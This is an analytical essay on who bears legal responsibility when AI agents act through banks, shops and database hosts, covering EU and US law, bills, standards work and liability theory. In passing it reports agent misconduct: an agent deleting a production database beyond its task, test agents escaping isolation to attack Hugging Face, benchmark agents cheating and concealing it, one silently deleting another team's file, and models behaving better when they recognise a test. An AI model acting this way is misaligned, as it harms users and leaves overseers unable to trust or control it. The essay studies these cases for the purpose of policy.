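Lawmakers have already dealt with a version of this dispute in banking. Budgeting and payment apps used to ask customers for their bank passwords and log in as them, much as a browser agent uses a customer's session. Banks objected on security grounds, and the apps replied that banks wanted to keep their customers captive.

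The EU's second Payment Services Directive, adopted in 2015, settled this question for banks by placing duties on both the bank and the company seeking access. A company that wants to read account data or start payments must first register with a national regulator or obtain its authorisation, and must identify itself to the bank each time it connects. If the customer agrees, the bank must cooperate. It may not insist on a contract with the company, or treat the company's payment orders worse than the customer's own without an objective reason.

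For an ordinary online payment, the customer must also prove her identity to the bank in two independent ways, and her approval is valid only for that amount and payee. Some payments, such as those for small sums, are exempt. Where the rule applies, an injected instruction that changed the payee would invalidate the approval, whichever app had sent the order.

| Decision | US online shop | EU bank, for payment accounts |
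|---|---|---|
| Make outside software identify itself | May require it in its terms | The directive requires it |
| Insist on a contract first | Yes | No |
| Refuse all outside companies | Usually | No |
| Refuse one company | Usually, for almost any reason | Only on evidence of unauthorised or fraudulent access, which the bank must report to the regulator |

The last row would cause problems with AI agents. A bank can shut out a company after unauthorised payments have occurred. It is less clear whether it could do so before any customer had lost money, on the grounds that researchers had shown the company's agent was easy to fool. Similar rules for agents would probably need to allow refusal based on a demonstrated weakness, and have someone other than the service judge whether the weakness was serious.

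Requiring platforms to admit agents would also cost more than a small shop could afford. Unlike small shops, banks are large, already regulated, and offer accounts similar enough to support a common set of operations. A duty to admit agents would be easier to justify for a few very large platforms, because they do the most harm by excluding agents and can most easily afford the expense.

The US has moved towards the European approach and then partly back. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 entitles consumers to their own financial data, and in October 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a rule to implement this. The rule would have required banks to share a customer's data for free with a company she had authorised. Banks could have refused over a specific security risk if they applied the same standard to everyone. The company could have collected only what its service reasonably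 needed, and would have had to ask her again each year. The rule covered data, including the details needed to start a payment, but did not require banks to accept payment orders from outside companies.

Banks sued at once. The bureau, under new leadership, first told the court that its rule was unlawful and then decided to rewrite it. In August 2025 it asked for comments on whether banks should be able to charge for access and on who may act for a consumer. The question of who may act for a consumer matters for AI because the 2010 law defines "consumer" to include an "agent, trustee, or representative" acting for an individual. Congress meant agents in the legal sense, and banks dispute whether a data company qualifies. In October 2025 a federal judge in Kentucky barred the bureau from enforcing the rule until it finished reconsidering it.

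With the rule suspended, the terms of access are negotiated privately. JPMorgan Chase told data companies in July 2025 that it would start charging them, and by September it had agreed on fees with Plaid, whose connector Muse's users have used heavily. Such a deal keeps the connection open, but the price depends on bargaining power, and a small agent developer has far less of it than Plaid.

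## Whom do present law and standards hold responsible?

When an agent with a valid credential makes a mistake, the person or company whose account it used usually bears the loss. They may be able to recover some of it from the agent's developer. The service that carried out the request is rarely liable, though banks and card issuers sometimes are. Neither US nor EU law gives services a general duty to limit AI agents. Courts have decided very few cases about agents, so lawyers mostly apply rules written for people and simpler software.

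### Terms of service and negligence

Suppose the lamp shop's support agent misreads a list and refunds $40 to each of 200 customers who had no complaint. The payment service receives 200 valid requests and pays out $8,000. The law generally lets the shop reclaim money it paid by mistake, but pursuing 200 people for $40 each would probably cost more than it brought in, so the shop may try to recover the money from the payment service instead.

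A customer's contract with its host will probably prevent it from recovering much of its loss from the host. Business terms typically make the account holder responsible for whatever happens under the account. Amazon's cloud agreement, for example, has long made customers responsible even for activity they didn't authorise, unless Amazon's breach caused it. It also limits most claims against Amazon to what the customer paid for the service in the previous twelve months. Under a cap like that, a company that pays $50 a month for a database could recover at most $600 for losing it, even if it proved that the host was at fault. US courts usually enforce such terms between businesses, though many states make an exception for gross negligence.

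People who have no contract with the service can sue for negligence. They must show that the service owed them a duty of care, that it was less careful than a reasonable company, and that this caused a loss the law compensates. The car rental firms that lost their bookings in the PocketOS deletion were customers of PocketOS, not of its host, Railway. They could argue that a reasonable host would have applied its 48-hour undo period to deletions made through the API as well as through the website.

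The firms would probably struggle to win. Many US states follow the economic loss rule, which restricts negligence claims for purely financial harm, with no injury or property damage. Railway could also put much of the blame on PocketOS for leaving a powerful token where an agent could read it. US federal courts do not accept a later repair as proof of earlier negligence, because doing so could discourage companies from making repairs. The firms therefore couldn't rely on Railway's later decision to extend the undo period, but they could point out that the website had already offered one for months, which shows that the safeguard was practical.

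It has become harder for companies that use AI to deny responsibility for what it does. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares, and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own words. Since January 2026, California has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They may still argue that someone else was at fault. A service that merely receives an agent's request hasn't developed, modified or used the agent in any ordinary sense, so the California law mostly applies to other parties.

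### Contracts made by electronic agents

US law accepted contracts made by software long before language models existed. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999 that every state except New York has adopted, defines an "electronic agent" as a program that acts without a person reviewing each step. Under the Act, two such programs can form a contract even if nobody knows about it at the time. A federal law from 2000 also requires the program's action to be legally attributable to the person it would bind.

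If a customer sets her agent to buy a lamp and it orders one for $300, the shop can usually hold her to the purchase. The outcome is less clear if she had told the agent to spend no more than $45. A human assistant who overspent could still bind her if she had led the shop to believe that the assistant had authority. But those rules concern people and companies. American legal scholars have traditionally treated a program as its user's instrument, so the shop would probably argue that she placed the order herself.

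The 1999 law does give shops some reason to let customers correct mistakes. If a customer types 10 lamps instead of 1 and the shop's software gives her no chance to correct the error, she can cancel the order, as long as she notifies the shop promptly, returns the goods and hasn't benefited from them. The shop can't remove this right in its terms. An ordinary confirmation page satisfies the rule.

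But the rule covers an error that an individual makes while dealing with someone else's program. If her own agent enters the 10, the wording doesn't clearly apply, and she may have to rely on the general law of mistake. In a harder example from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a user asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets a much more expensive booking than she expected, even though the agent followed her instruction and the hotel did nothing wrong.

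### Unauthorised payments

Banks take on more of the loss than other services. Under the US Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978, a consumer who reports a stolen card or login within two business days of learning of the theft loses at most $50, and the bank must prove that a disputed transfer was authorised. However, if the consumer gave someone her card or login, the rules treat that person's transfers as authorised, even those that exceed her instructions, until she tells the bank to stop accepting transfers by that person.

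It isn't settled how this applies to an AI agent. If the agent is the customer's tool, as the appeals court held under the anti-hacking law in Amazon's case against Perplexity, she made the transfer herself. If it is more like someone she gave her login to, she is responsible even when it exceeds her instructions. Either way, she would probably bear the loss when the agent misunderstands her. She has a better argument if an attacker's hidden instruction redirects the payment, because she never gave the attacker access. The bank would reply that the order came through software she had connected herself.

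Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which the states have adopted, governs most transfers between business accounts. It is probably the closest US law comes to rewarding a service for checking automated requests. The bank and its customer agree on a security procedure, such as a code or a confirming phone call. If the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank follows it in good faith, the customer usually must pay even for an order it never authorised. If the procedure isn't reasonable, the bank bears the loss.

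To decide what is reasonable, a court considers the size and frequency of the customer's usual payments and what similar banks do. If the bank offers the lamp shop a reasonable procedure with approval by phone, but the shop insists on a weaker one so that its agent can pay suppliers overnight, the shop can agree in writing to take on the risk.

Article 4A also covers duplicate payments. Suppose the bank and the shop have agreed to detect duplicates by numbering each order, and the shop's agent numbers its orders correctly but sends one twice. If the bank would have caught the duplicate by following the procedure, the shop doesn't have to pay for it. The rule applies only if the two sides have agreed on such a procedure, and it doesn't protect the shop if the agent was authorised to pay a supplier and chose a bad one.

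EU rules are stricter for banks. A bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. If the bank didn't ask for two independent proofs of identity where the law requires them, the customer pays nothing unless she acted fraudulently. The bank can't avoid this by showing that the request carried a valid credential. But if an agent persuades the customer to approve the wrong payment on her own phone, the bank may well treat the payment as authorised.

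### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products, even without proof of negligence. It replaces a 1985 directive and settles an old dispute by defining software as a product, whether it runs on the customer's computer or is used over the internet. A company that sells an AI agent therefore counts as a manufacturer. Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and the new rules apply to products that reach the market after that date.

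A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect. Courts have to consider, among other things, the foreseeable effects of other products connected to it and of the product's ability to keep learning. A court can presume a defect if the injured person shows that one is likely and the case is so technical that she would find it excessively difficult to prove. The manufacturer can't exclude its liability in its terms of service.

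If a consumer's agent deletes her family photographs from an online storage service, she might claim against the agent's developer, since the directive covers the destruction of data not used for professional purposes. The developer can't reduce her compensation by arguing that the service should have had an undo period. It can only try to recover part of the money from the service afterwards. If the service can restore the photographs at no cost to her, for example because it has an undo period, she may have no loss to claim for and the developer may owe her nothing.

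The directive can also apply to the service itself, in two ways. First, the store's software may be a defective product if it offers less protection against accidental deletion than people are entitled to expect. Second, a digital service can count as a component of somebody else's product if the product needs it for one of its functions and the manufacturer arranged or agreed to the connection. A calendar service that a developer builds into its agent might qualify, but a shop whose website the agent visits uninvited probably wouldn't. The directive doesn't cover services as such, so courts will have to decide how to distinguish them from software.

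Most losses described so far would fall outside the directive. Only individuals can claim, and they can't claim for purely financial loss. This excludes the shop's $8,000 in mistaken refunds and PocketOS's loss of business records. In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have made fault-based claims easier to prove, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

American courts have not settled whether AI is a product. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* describes *Garcia v. Character.AI*, in which a court let a product liability claim proceed against a chatbot's developer. That case doesn't concern an agent acting through an outside service. US product liability law also generally excludes purely financial losses, so even with a broad definition of "product", it would not cover the losses from many mistaken agent requests.

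### Providers and deployers under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act places its duties mainly on providers, who develop an AI system or model and market it under their own name, and on deployers, who use a system in their professional work. A consumer who runs an agent at home is not a deployer, and an email service or shop does not become one merely because agents send it requests.

The heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applications or assess people's creditworthiness. A refund agent is unlikely to be high-risk. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, build in logging, protect it against attacks and make human oversight possible. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and keep any logs it controls for at least six months. Most of these duties were due to begin in August 2026, but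 in November 2025 the Commission proposed to delay them by up to sixteen months.

Separate rules require providers of the most capable general-purpose models, the kind that agent developers build on, to test for serious risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. None of these rules specifies how precise a payment service's permissions should be.

The Act does require a company that supplies a tool or service forming part of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with the system's provider. The agreement must cover the information and technical access the provider needs to comply with the Act. If a developer built a recruitment agent around a job site's API, the job site might have to explain how its interface works and help the developer test it, but it wouldn't have to limit what the agent does on the site.

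European services have more direct duties under laws that don't mention agents. The General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations that hold personal data, and companies that process it for them, to protect it against accidental loss and be able to restore access promptly after an incident. A database host that couldn't restore customers' deleted bookings might have breached this duty, whether a person or an agent had requested the deletion. The EU's NIS2 directive on cybersecurity requires larger cloud providers and online marketplaces, among others, to manage access and backups. Both laws require security appropriate to the risk, so as agents make accidental deletion more likely, regulators could reasonably expect more from services without any change to the laws' wording.

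### US bills on who pays

The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). Suing under existing law is one of the main ways to get redress while federal legislation moves slowly, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026).

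But existing law may leave nobody to sue. Hacking under the main federal statute requires intent, which is hard to show if the agent acted on its own. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, told Bloomberg that an agent could do things that would be crimes for a person, "and yet no one could be liable under current law." It is also unclear whether the company that built a model or the business that used it should pay. In *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, Eastland (2026) expects conflicts over this.

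An attack in July on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, made the gap more obvious. Hugging Face announced that AI agents had broken into part of its systems. OpenAI then reported that the agents were its own and had escaped from a test environment that was supposed to be isolated. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the evaluation group METR later investigated and found that about 700 agents had carried out the attack, and that more than 1,200 had exchanged messages and files on an unsanctioned message board.

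Several members of Congress have since proposed to make developers liable. The table includes two older proposals for comparison.

| Proposal | Who would pay or face penalties | Under what conditions |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Developers | A model takes unintended action against a third party |
| CLAIM Act, discussion draft | Developers | An agent causes harm, even if the developer took reasonable care |
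| Bill from Senators Hawley and Murphy | Developers and operators of agents | An agent hacks into a system; developers must put reasonable limits on hacking skills |
| AI LEAD Act | Developers, and sometimes deployers | The product is defective, or a deployer modifies or misuses it |
| Senator Blackburn's draft | Developers, and sometimes deployers | Similar to the AI LEAD Act; either party may owe the full amount |

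*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls the SAFE AI Act's liability rules ambitious. The Act's sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, published an outline on 19 November. In their announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs described the proposal as a floor that states could build on. The announcement emphasised safety frameworks, incident reports and civil penalties, and didn't mention the liability rules.

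In the SAFE AI Act, "third party" would presumably include a service that an agent attacks, such as Hugging Face. The bill may help the lamp shop less. The shop lost $8,000 through an agent it had deployed itself, so it might not count as a third party to the agent's actions. The payment service would count, but it lost nothing.

*Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue. The act would apply even to careful developers, so plaintiffs would not have to prove that a developer had overlooked a known safeguard. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that the narrower Hawley and Murphy bill would add criminal as well as civil liability, but only for hacking incidents. If an agent uses a valid token to delete the wrong database, that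 might not count as hacking.

The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act*, a 2025 bill, has separate liability sections for developers and deployers but none for outside services. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) explains that a deployer could ask a court to dismiss the claim against it if the developer is available and solvent. Under Blackburn's draft, courts could hold the developer and the deployer each liable for the whole amount, so an injured person could collect everything from whichever had money. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* describes this as joint and several liability.

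A developer that is liable to the public might require its business customers by contract to reimburse it, which would shift the loss back to the deployer. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for stricter AI regulation, would void such contracts with the developers of the most advanced models, along with waivers of liability.

### The bill that would bind platforms

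The AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner introduced on 21 July 2026, would place duties on the services themselves. Large platforms would have to let users appoint an agent to act for them "on the same terms as a user". They would also have to offer agents an interface on fair and nondiscriminatory terms, and could not simply exclude outside agents or favour their own. FindKnowDo's *Senator Warner Circulates Draft Bill on AI Agents* reports that the June draft covered social media, shopping, personal finance and AI services with more than 50 million monthly US users, so the lamp shop would be exempt.

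The platform could still impose security conditions on agents and revoke a malicious agent's access, but it would have to report refusals to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, which could review them. Agents would access the platform through a separate interface. The bill doesn't address agents that operate the user's own browser, as Perplexity's does.

Agent providers would have to register with the FTC before using these interfaces. Much like a lawyer or trustee, they would have a duty to follow their users' instructions, avoid conflicts of interest, protect data and keep records that others can audit. Users couldn't sign these duties away. According to a summary from the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026), an agent would also have to make clear to websites that it had valid authorisation.

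The bill would therefore regulate both parties to the connection, but it barely addresses who bears losses. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that it doesn't determine when an agent legally binds its user. It also doesn't divide the loss among users, sellers, platforms and agent providers when an authenticated agent does something it wasn't authorised to do. A platform might have to admit an agent without knowing whether it would pay for the agent's mistakes. The firm also notes that mandatory access might give attackers more ways in.

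### Whom the official guidance addresses

NIST started its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. The initiative encourages industry to develop standards, supports open protocols, and funds or conducts research on agents' security and identity, but it doesn't impose duties on anyone.

In a more detailed concept paper from the same month, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) propose a project to show how organisations can identify agents, limit their permissions and trace their actions to people. The project would use existing standards such as MCP, OAuth, OpenID Connect and SPIFFE. They ask industry, among other things, how to apply least privilege to an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict.

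The paper is for organisations that run agents on their own systems, where they have more control. Booth and colleagues leave out "external agents from untrusted sources" for now, though later work may cover agents that belong to the public. The guidance could help the lamp shop set up its own support agent, but it wouldn't help the shop deal with a customer's agent that claims a refund through the website, which is the harder problem for most services.

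NIST received over 600 formal responses. As of November it was still planning the demonstration project, according to the programme note for Galluzzo (2026), *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a talk by one of the paper's writers. The project is meant to produce a practice guide with worked examples built from commercially available technology. NIST later warned that businesses may struggle to recognise consumers' agents, without saying which party should fix the problem.

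The OpenID Foundation, which maintains the OpenID Connect login standard, published a paper on identity for agents in October 2025, mainly for developers, standards bodies and companies that use agents. The paper concludes that today's standards work reasonably well when an agent stays within one organisation, but less well when it crosses into others or delegates to further agents. It favours delegation over impersonation. Services have to change their own software to support delegation, so the advice also applies to them, even where it is addressed to others.

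Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, which its Infocomm Media Development Authority launched in January 2026, puts more emphasis on the deployer. It advises organisations to assess an agent's risks before using it, restrict its tools and access, keep people accountable for it, and teach users to use it responsibly. Under the framework, an organisation remains accountable for what its agents do, even if it bought them from someone else. The framework is voluntary, and it affects outside services mainly indirectly, because a deployer that follows its advice will want to buy services that offer sufficiently narrow permissions.

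### Progress at the IETF

The technical standards that services would need are at an earlier stage. In May 2026 the IETF circulated a draft of a new charter for its OAuth group for comment. According to IETF's *Web Authorization Protocol (oauth)* (2026), the group would develop ways to authorise automated agents that work on behalf of users, including agents that cross from one organisation's systems to another's. The draft set a target of December 2026 for submitting the specifications for transaction tokens and OAuth 2.1, which consolidates the existing standard, but set no date for the work on agents.

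At the group's meeting on 1 June, George Fletcher reported that people had submitted 32 drafts about agents and delegation in six months, according to IETF's *Minutes interim-2026-oauth-03* (2026). Fletcher worried that a broader charter would achieve little if "the same three people" did all the work, and Bjorn Hjelm said the participants were considering solutions without agreeing on the problem. Pieter Kasselman thought that some repairs to existing systems could come soon, but that replacing the underlying infrastructure might take nearly a decade.

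A separate proposal, agentproto, would create a new group to develop protocols for communication between agents. About 200 people voted on it at a meeting in Vienna on 23 July. IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026) gives these results, among others:

| Question | Yes | No | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the IETF the right place for this work? | 158 | 30 | 14 |
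| Is the proposed initial scope correct? | 38 | 124 | 40 |
| Should the IETF form a group with this charter? | 154 | 51 | 5 |
| Would you write or review drafts? | 137 | 17 | 40 |
| Would you implement the protocols? | 42 | 28 | 40 |

Many participants evidently wanted a group but not this plan. Laurent Ciavaglia, who supported the proposal, cautioned that people who rejected the scope may have thought it incomplete rather than wrong. Less than a third as many people were willing to implement the protocols as to work on documents. That matters more for services, because an unused protocol doesn't constrain any agent.

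The votes didn't create the group. The meeting ended with plans for a new mailing list, where participants would revise the scope and the chairs would check for consensus. Even if the IETF forms the group, that group is unlikely to decide what agents may do. Suresh Krishnan, who presented part of the proposal, said he expected the OAuth group to do that work.

Two participants asked about responsibility directly. Thomas Hardjono asked whether the framework would identify an agent's owner for legal liability, and said that the American Bar Association was interested. Naveed Ihsanullah pointed out that a dispute about an agent's actions may last much longer than its session and credentials. An audit log is only useful if someone can later find out who was responsible for the agent. He asked whether the work would include a lasting record of ownership or whether another group was supposed to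 provide it. The minutes don't record an answer to either question.

### How a voluntary standard becomes binding

An IETF standard is a published agreement about how software should work, and following it is voluntary. The rules marked "MUST" in MCP are voluntary too. A service that ignores them can't accurately claim to conform to the protocol, but it hasn't broken any law.

A contract can make a private standard binding. The payment card industry's security standard, for example, comes from a private council, but a shop that wants to accept cards usually has to agree to follow it in its contract with a payment company. Services can use the same method on agents. If a bank accepts only tokens bound to a key, every agent developer that wants access to the bank must support such tokens.

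A large buyer can have a similar effect. US defence contracts require contractors to follow NIST's guidance on protecting sensitive information. If big companies refused to buy cloud services without read-only tokens or an undo period for API requests, hosts would have a commercial reason to add them well before any legislature acted.

Legislators can also write a standard into law or reward companies for following it. Under the AI AGENT Act, NIST would identify suitable protocols for agents' identity and permissions, or develop standards where none existed. A provider with certification from a recognised body would be presumed to have complied with the law unless an opponent proved otherwise.

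Even without a statute, courts sometimes require more care than is usual in an industry. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, two tugboats lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the appeals court held the owners responsible because the equipment was available and its value was plain. A customer could make a similar argument against a database host that had no undo period, and a published standard recommending one would strengthen the argument. The host's terms of service and the economic loss rule might still defeat the claim.

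## Who should bear the duty to constrain agents?

Current law mostly determines who pays after an agent makes a mistake. People who want to change the law disagree about who should have to prevent the mistake. Some would give that duty to the agent's developer, others to the service that carries out the request or to whoever set the agent to work. Still others would divide the duty so that each party is responsible for what it controls.

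### The case for the agent developer

An agent's developer can correct a fault for every customer at once, while a service the agent connects to can protect only its own customers. If the agent tends to delete files without checking what they are, the developer can retrain the model or add a check to the agent software. The next version will behave better at every bank, shop and database host it connects to.

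*Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes two legal theories that would give developers a financial reason to constrain their agents. Under product liability, which Sharkey and Gordon-Tapiero have both written about, a developer pays for harm from a defective design. Under unjust enrichment, which Gordon-Tapiero has also worked on, a court makes a company give up profits it earned unfairly at other people's expense. Unjust enrichment could help where each victim's loss is too small to be worth a lawsuit, because the court looks at what the company gained.

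Test results suggest that developers have a good deal of control over how their agents behave. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure, among other things, how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Each model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Of 20 models, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, at 0.8%. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, at 62.8% (Faisal 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in only 8.0% of runs, so even one company's models can differ widely.

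Some of this cheating would affect other people. In one run, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

The scores are less precise than they look. The estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 is 4.1%, but Faisal reports a margin of error from 1.2% to 7.8%. A low score also does not mean that an agent is safe in other ways. The newest Gemini models were among the best at resisting prompt injection, but models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the top seven places for not cheating. Gray Swan pays for its public tests, but it also sells private tests to AI developers.

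A model may also behave better when it recognises a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on one task that tempted it to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with an extra line identifying the task as part of a benchmark. The experiment took only a couple of days and peralice calls the results very tentative, but they give reason to doubt that a developer's test scores will hold in a real shop.

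No developer has reduced the rate to zero either. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks and found that all five cheated and most didn't admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

### The case for the service

Only the service can refuse a request. Its engineers also defined its operations, so they know which ones read data and which destroy it.

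A service's safeguards apply to every caller, including agents that people build for themselves from free models, for which there may be no company to hold responsible. This matters because the four models with downloadable weights in Gray Swan's test cheated in 16.6% to 44.1% of runs.

In *Agents Inherit Your Governance* (2026), Kin Lane, who runs API Evangelist, tells API providers that agents are already calling their APIs through customers' assistants and other companies' products, and that providers have no say in whether this happens. Those agents inherited whatever governance the provider had, or lacked, on the day they arrived. On this view, a host that offers all-powerful tokens and instant deletion has already made a decision about agents, even if nobody there has thought about them.

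*Operational Agency* (2026) makes a legal argument for holding operators responsible when agents interacting on their platforms cause harm. An agent on such a platform may pick up a harmful strategy from thousands of others, so nobody can trace the harm to one person's choices. But the operator chose to let agents interact without limits or moderation, and courts could judge that choice as they would a developer's decision to leave out content filters. The argument is weaker for a payment company, which did not set out to host agents and can normally trace each request to an account.

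### The case for the deployer or user

The deployer picks the agent, gives it credentials and benefits from its work. The deployer also knows things nobody else does, such as which of two databases holds the only copy of this month's orders. The anonymous *API Liability Framework* turns this into a simple rule that every API call must map to a specific person who is liable for it. Nobody could then blame the software, and people would have a strong reason to be careful about what they connect.

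Negligence law is gentler on users, because a court asks what the user could have foreseen. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), which discusses UK law, points out that an agent may make hundreds of decisions after a single prompt, many of them unforeseeable. It predicts that the case against users will grow stronger as the risks become widely known. Crane could fairly say that he hadn't expected a coding agent to delete his company's database, but it will be harder for later founders to say the same.

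*How to Count AIs* (2026) objects that making people pay for harm they had no practical way to prevent deters nothing. It proposes that people deploy capable agents through a special limited-liability entity. The entity would be liable first, though existing legal doctrines would still make the owner liable in some cases.

That objection is strongest for consumers. Someone who asks a dot to return a television can't inspect the agent, though she can choose which accounts it can access. A company can test an agent before using it, restrict its keys and keep a backup elsewhere. Public test results also make it harder for the company to claim it didn't know the risks. If it picks a model that cheats in half of its runs when a much better one is available, it surely bears some of the blame.

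### The case for dividing the duty

*Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) proposes assigning each risk to the party best able to prevent, monitor or control it. A certifier would check agents against published requirements, and a platform would not be allowed to refuse a certified agent merely because it is automated. The table applies this division of risk to the lamp shop.

| Party | Would answer for | Example |
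|---|---|---|
| Agent developer | Actions outside the authorised task, missing logs, ignoring a cancellation | The support agent refunds orders that nobody mentioned |
| Service | Weak login or interface security, unfair refusal of certified agents | The payment service blocks a certified agent to favour its own |
| Account holder | Fraudulent instructions, knowingly overriding a required warning | The shop uses a sound agent to charge customers for lamps it never sent |
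| Certifier | Grossly negligent or corrupt reviews, outdated standards | The certifier keeps passing agents after learning of a serious weakness |

Lane wants both the companies that provide APIs and those that use them to be more accountable, and has written on API Evangelist that a provider should take responsibility for the problem if its platform doesn't work with software as its marketing promises. Zhou and Zhang argue from an engineering perspective that permission at one boundary doesn't carry over to the next. An agent may be allowed to read a document but not to send it to anyone, so the parties need to agree explicitly on who enforces each restriction.

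Responsibility is harder to assign when several parties fail at once. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that harm from AI can be hard to trace to a particular design choice, and that responsibility is spread across model developers, application builders, deployers and users. In the PocketOS deletion, the agent exceeded its task, the customer had left a powerful token in a file, and the host's API had no undo period. Under Zhang and Xu's division, the developer would presumably be responsible for the agent, while the platform's duties are mostly to admit agents fairly and keep its interface secure. Their division doesn't mention undo periods, so the host might bear no responsibility for lacking one.

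### Who can prevent the loss most cheaply?

Much of this dispute depends on the legal scholar Guido Calabresi's argument that the law should put the cost of an accident on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could have prevented it at the lowest cost. That party need not be at fault. The Federalist Society, an American lawyers' group, gives the example of a factory that pollutes the air around a house. If moving the household would cost less than cleaning up the factory, then on this theory the household may have to move.

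*Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (Calabresi and Hirschoff, 1972) compares its approach with Judge Learned Hand's negligence test. Under Hand's test, a defendant is negligent if it skipped a precaution that cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent, and the court must weigh the two itself. Calabresi and Hirschoff would have the court decide only which party was best placed to make that comparison and act on it. That party then pays for the accidents whether or not it was careless, so it has a reason to take the precautions that are worth their cost.

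The host is often a strong candidate for the duty to guard against an agent deleting a database, because it knows its own system and can add an undo period without anyone else's help. The payment service is a poor candidate for guarding against a refund on a lamp that arrived intact, because it would have to find out what condition the lamp arrived in.

### When should a gatekeeper answer for somebody else?

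Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should hold people liable for misconduct that they neither commit nor chiefly profit from, but might be able to prevent. Accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud are the classic cases. An accountant who refuses to sign off on the accounts can stop a fraud that regulators don't know about.

His article set out four conditions for such a duty. Penalties on the wrongdoer must be inadequate, and the gatekeeper must not have enough reason to act without the duty. The gatekeeper must also be able to prevent the misconduct reliably, and the duty must get it to do so at a reasonable cost.

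A database host meets most of these conditions for deletion. The builder of a home-made agent may be unable to pay damages. The host's contract usually leaves the loss with the customer, which weakens the host's own motive to prevent it. An undo period reliably reverses a deletion if somebody notices in time. The host meets the conditions much less well for data theft, because a valid request to read records may look the same whoever benefits from it. Most agent mistakes also aren't misconduct in Kraakman's sense, so his theory fits them only loosely.

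Courts have faced a similar question about goods that outside sellers sell on Amazon. A California appeals court held Amazon liable for a defective battery in 2020, partly to compensate victims and encourage safer products. Amazon controls who may sell on its site, and injured customers often can't find the seller. But courts elsewhere have rejected negligence claims against Amazon because it neither made nor designed the goods. A service that merely received an agent's request has a similar natural defence.

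*The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) sets a stricter standard in the context of corporate wrongdoing. Because gatekeeper liability adds to wrongdoers' own liability, it is justified only if the combination deters wrongdoing more cheaply than the alternatives. Applying this standard to agents means asking what a duty on services adds once developers have a duty too.

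### An example with invented figures

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a database host has 10,000 customers, and each has a 1-in-1,000 chance per year of an agent destroying $100,000 worth of its data. The host can expect ten such losses a year, or $1 million in total.

An undo period would cost the host $200,000 a year and prevent 90% of the loss, saving $900,000. If customers bought equally good protection separately at $300 each, they would spend $3 million to save the same amount. A sensible customer wouldn't buy it, because her expected loss is only $100 a year.

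The host is the cheapest cost avoider here by a wide margin, but it may not act, because it would pay the $200,000 while its customers got the benefit. It could recover the money by charging each customer an extra $20, which a customer who understood the risk would pay to avoid $90 of expected loss. But many customers can't tell from a price list how a host's API handles deletion.

Now suppose there are 50 such hosts, with total expected losses of $50 million. The agent's developer could spend $2 million on a measure that prevents 40% of the losses at every host.

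| Measures | Yearly cost of the measures | Remaining losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $50 million | $50 million |
| Protection that each customer buys | $150 million | $5 million | $155 million |
| Developer's measure only | $2 million | $30 million | $32 million |
| Undo periods only | $10 million | $5 million | $15 million |
| Undo periods and developer's measure | $12 million | $3 million | $15 million |

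By itself, the developer's measure saves $20 million, or $10 for every dollar spent. Undo periods save only $4.50 per dollar. A legislator who went by the return on each dollar would therefore place the duty on the developer alone, leaving society $17 million worse off than with undo periods.

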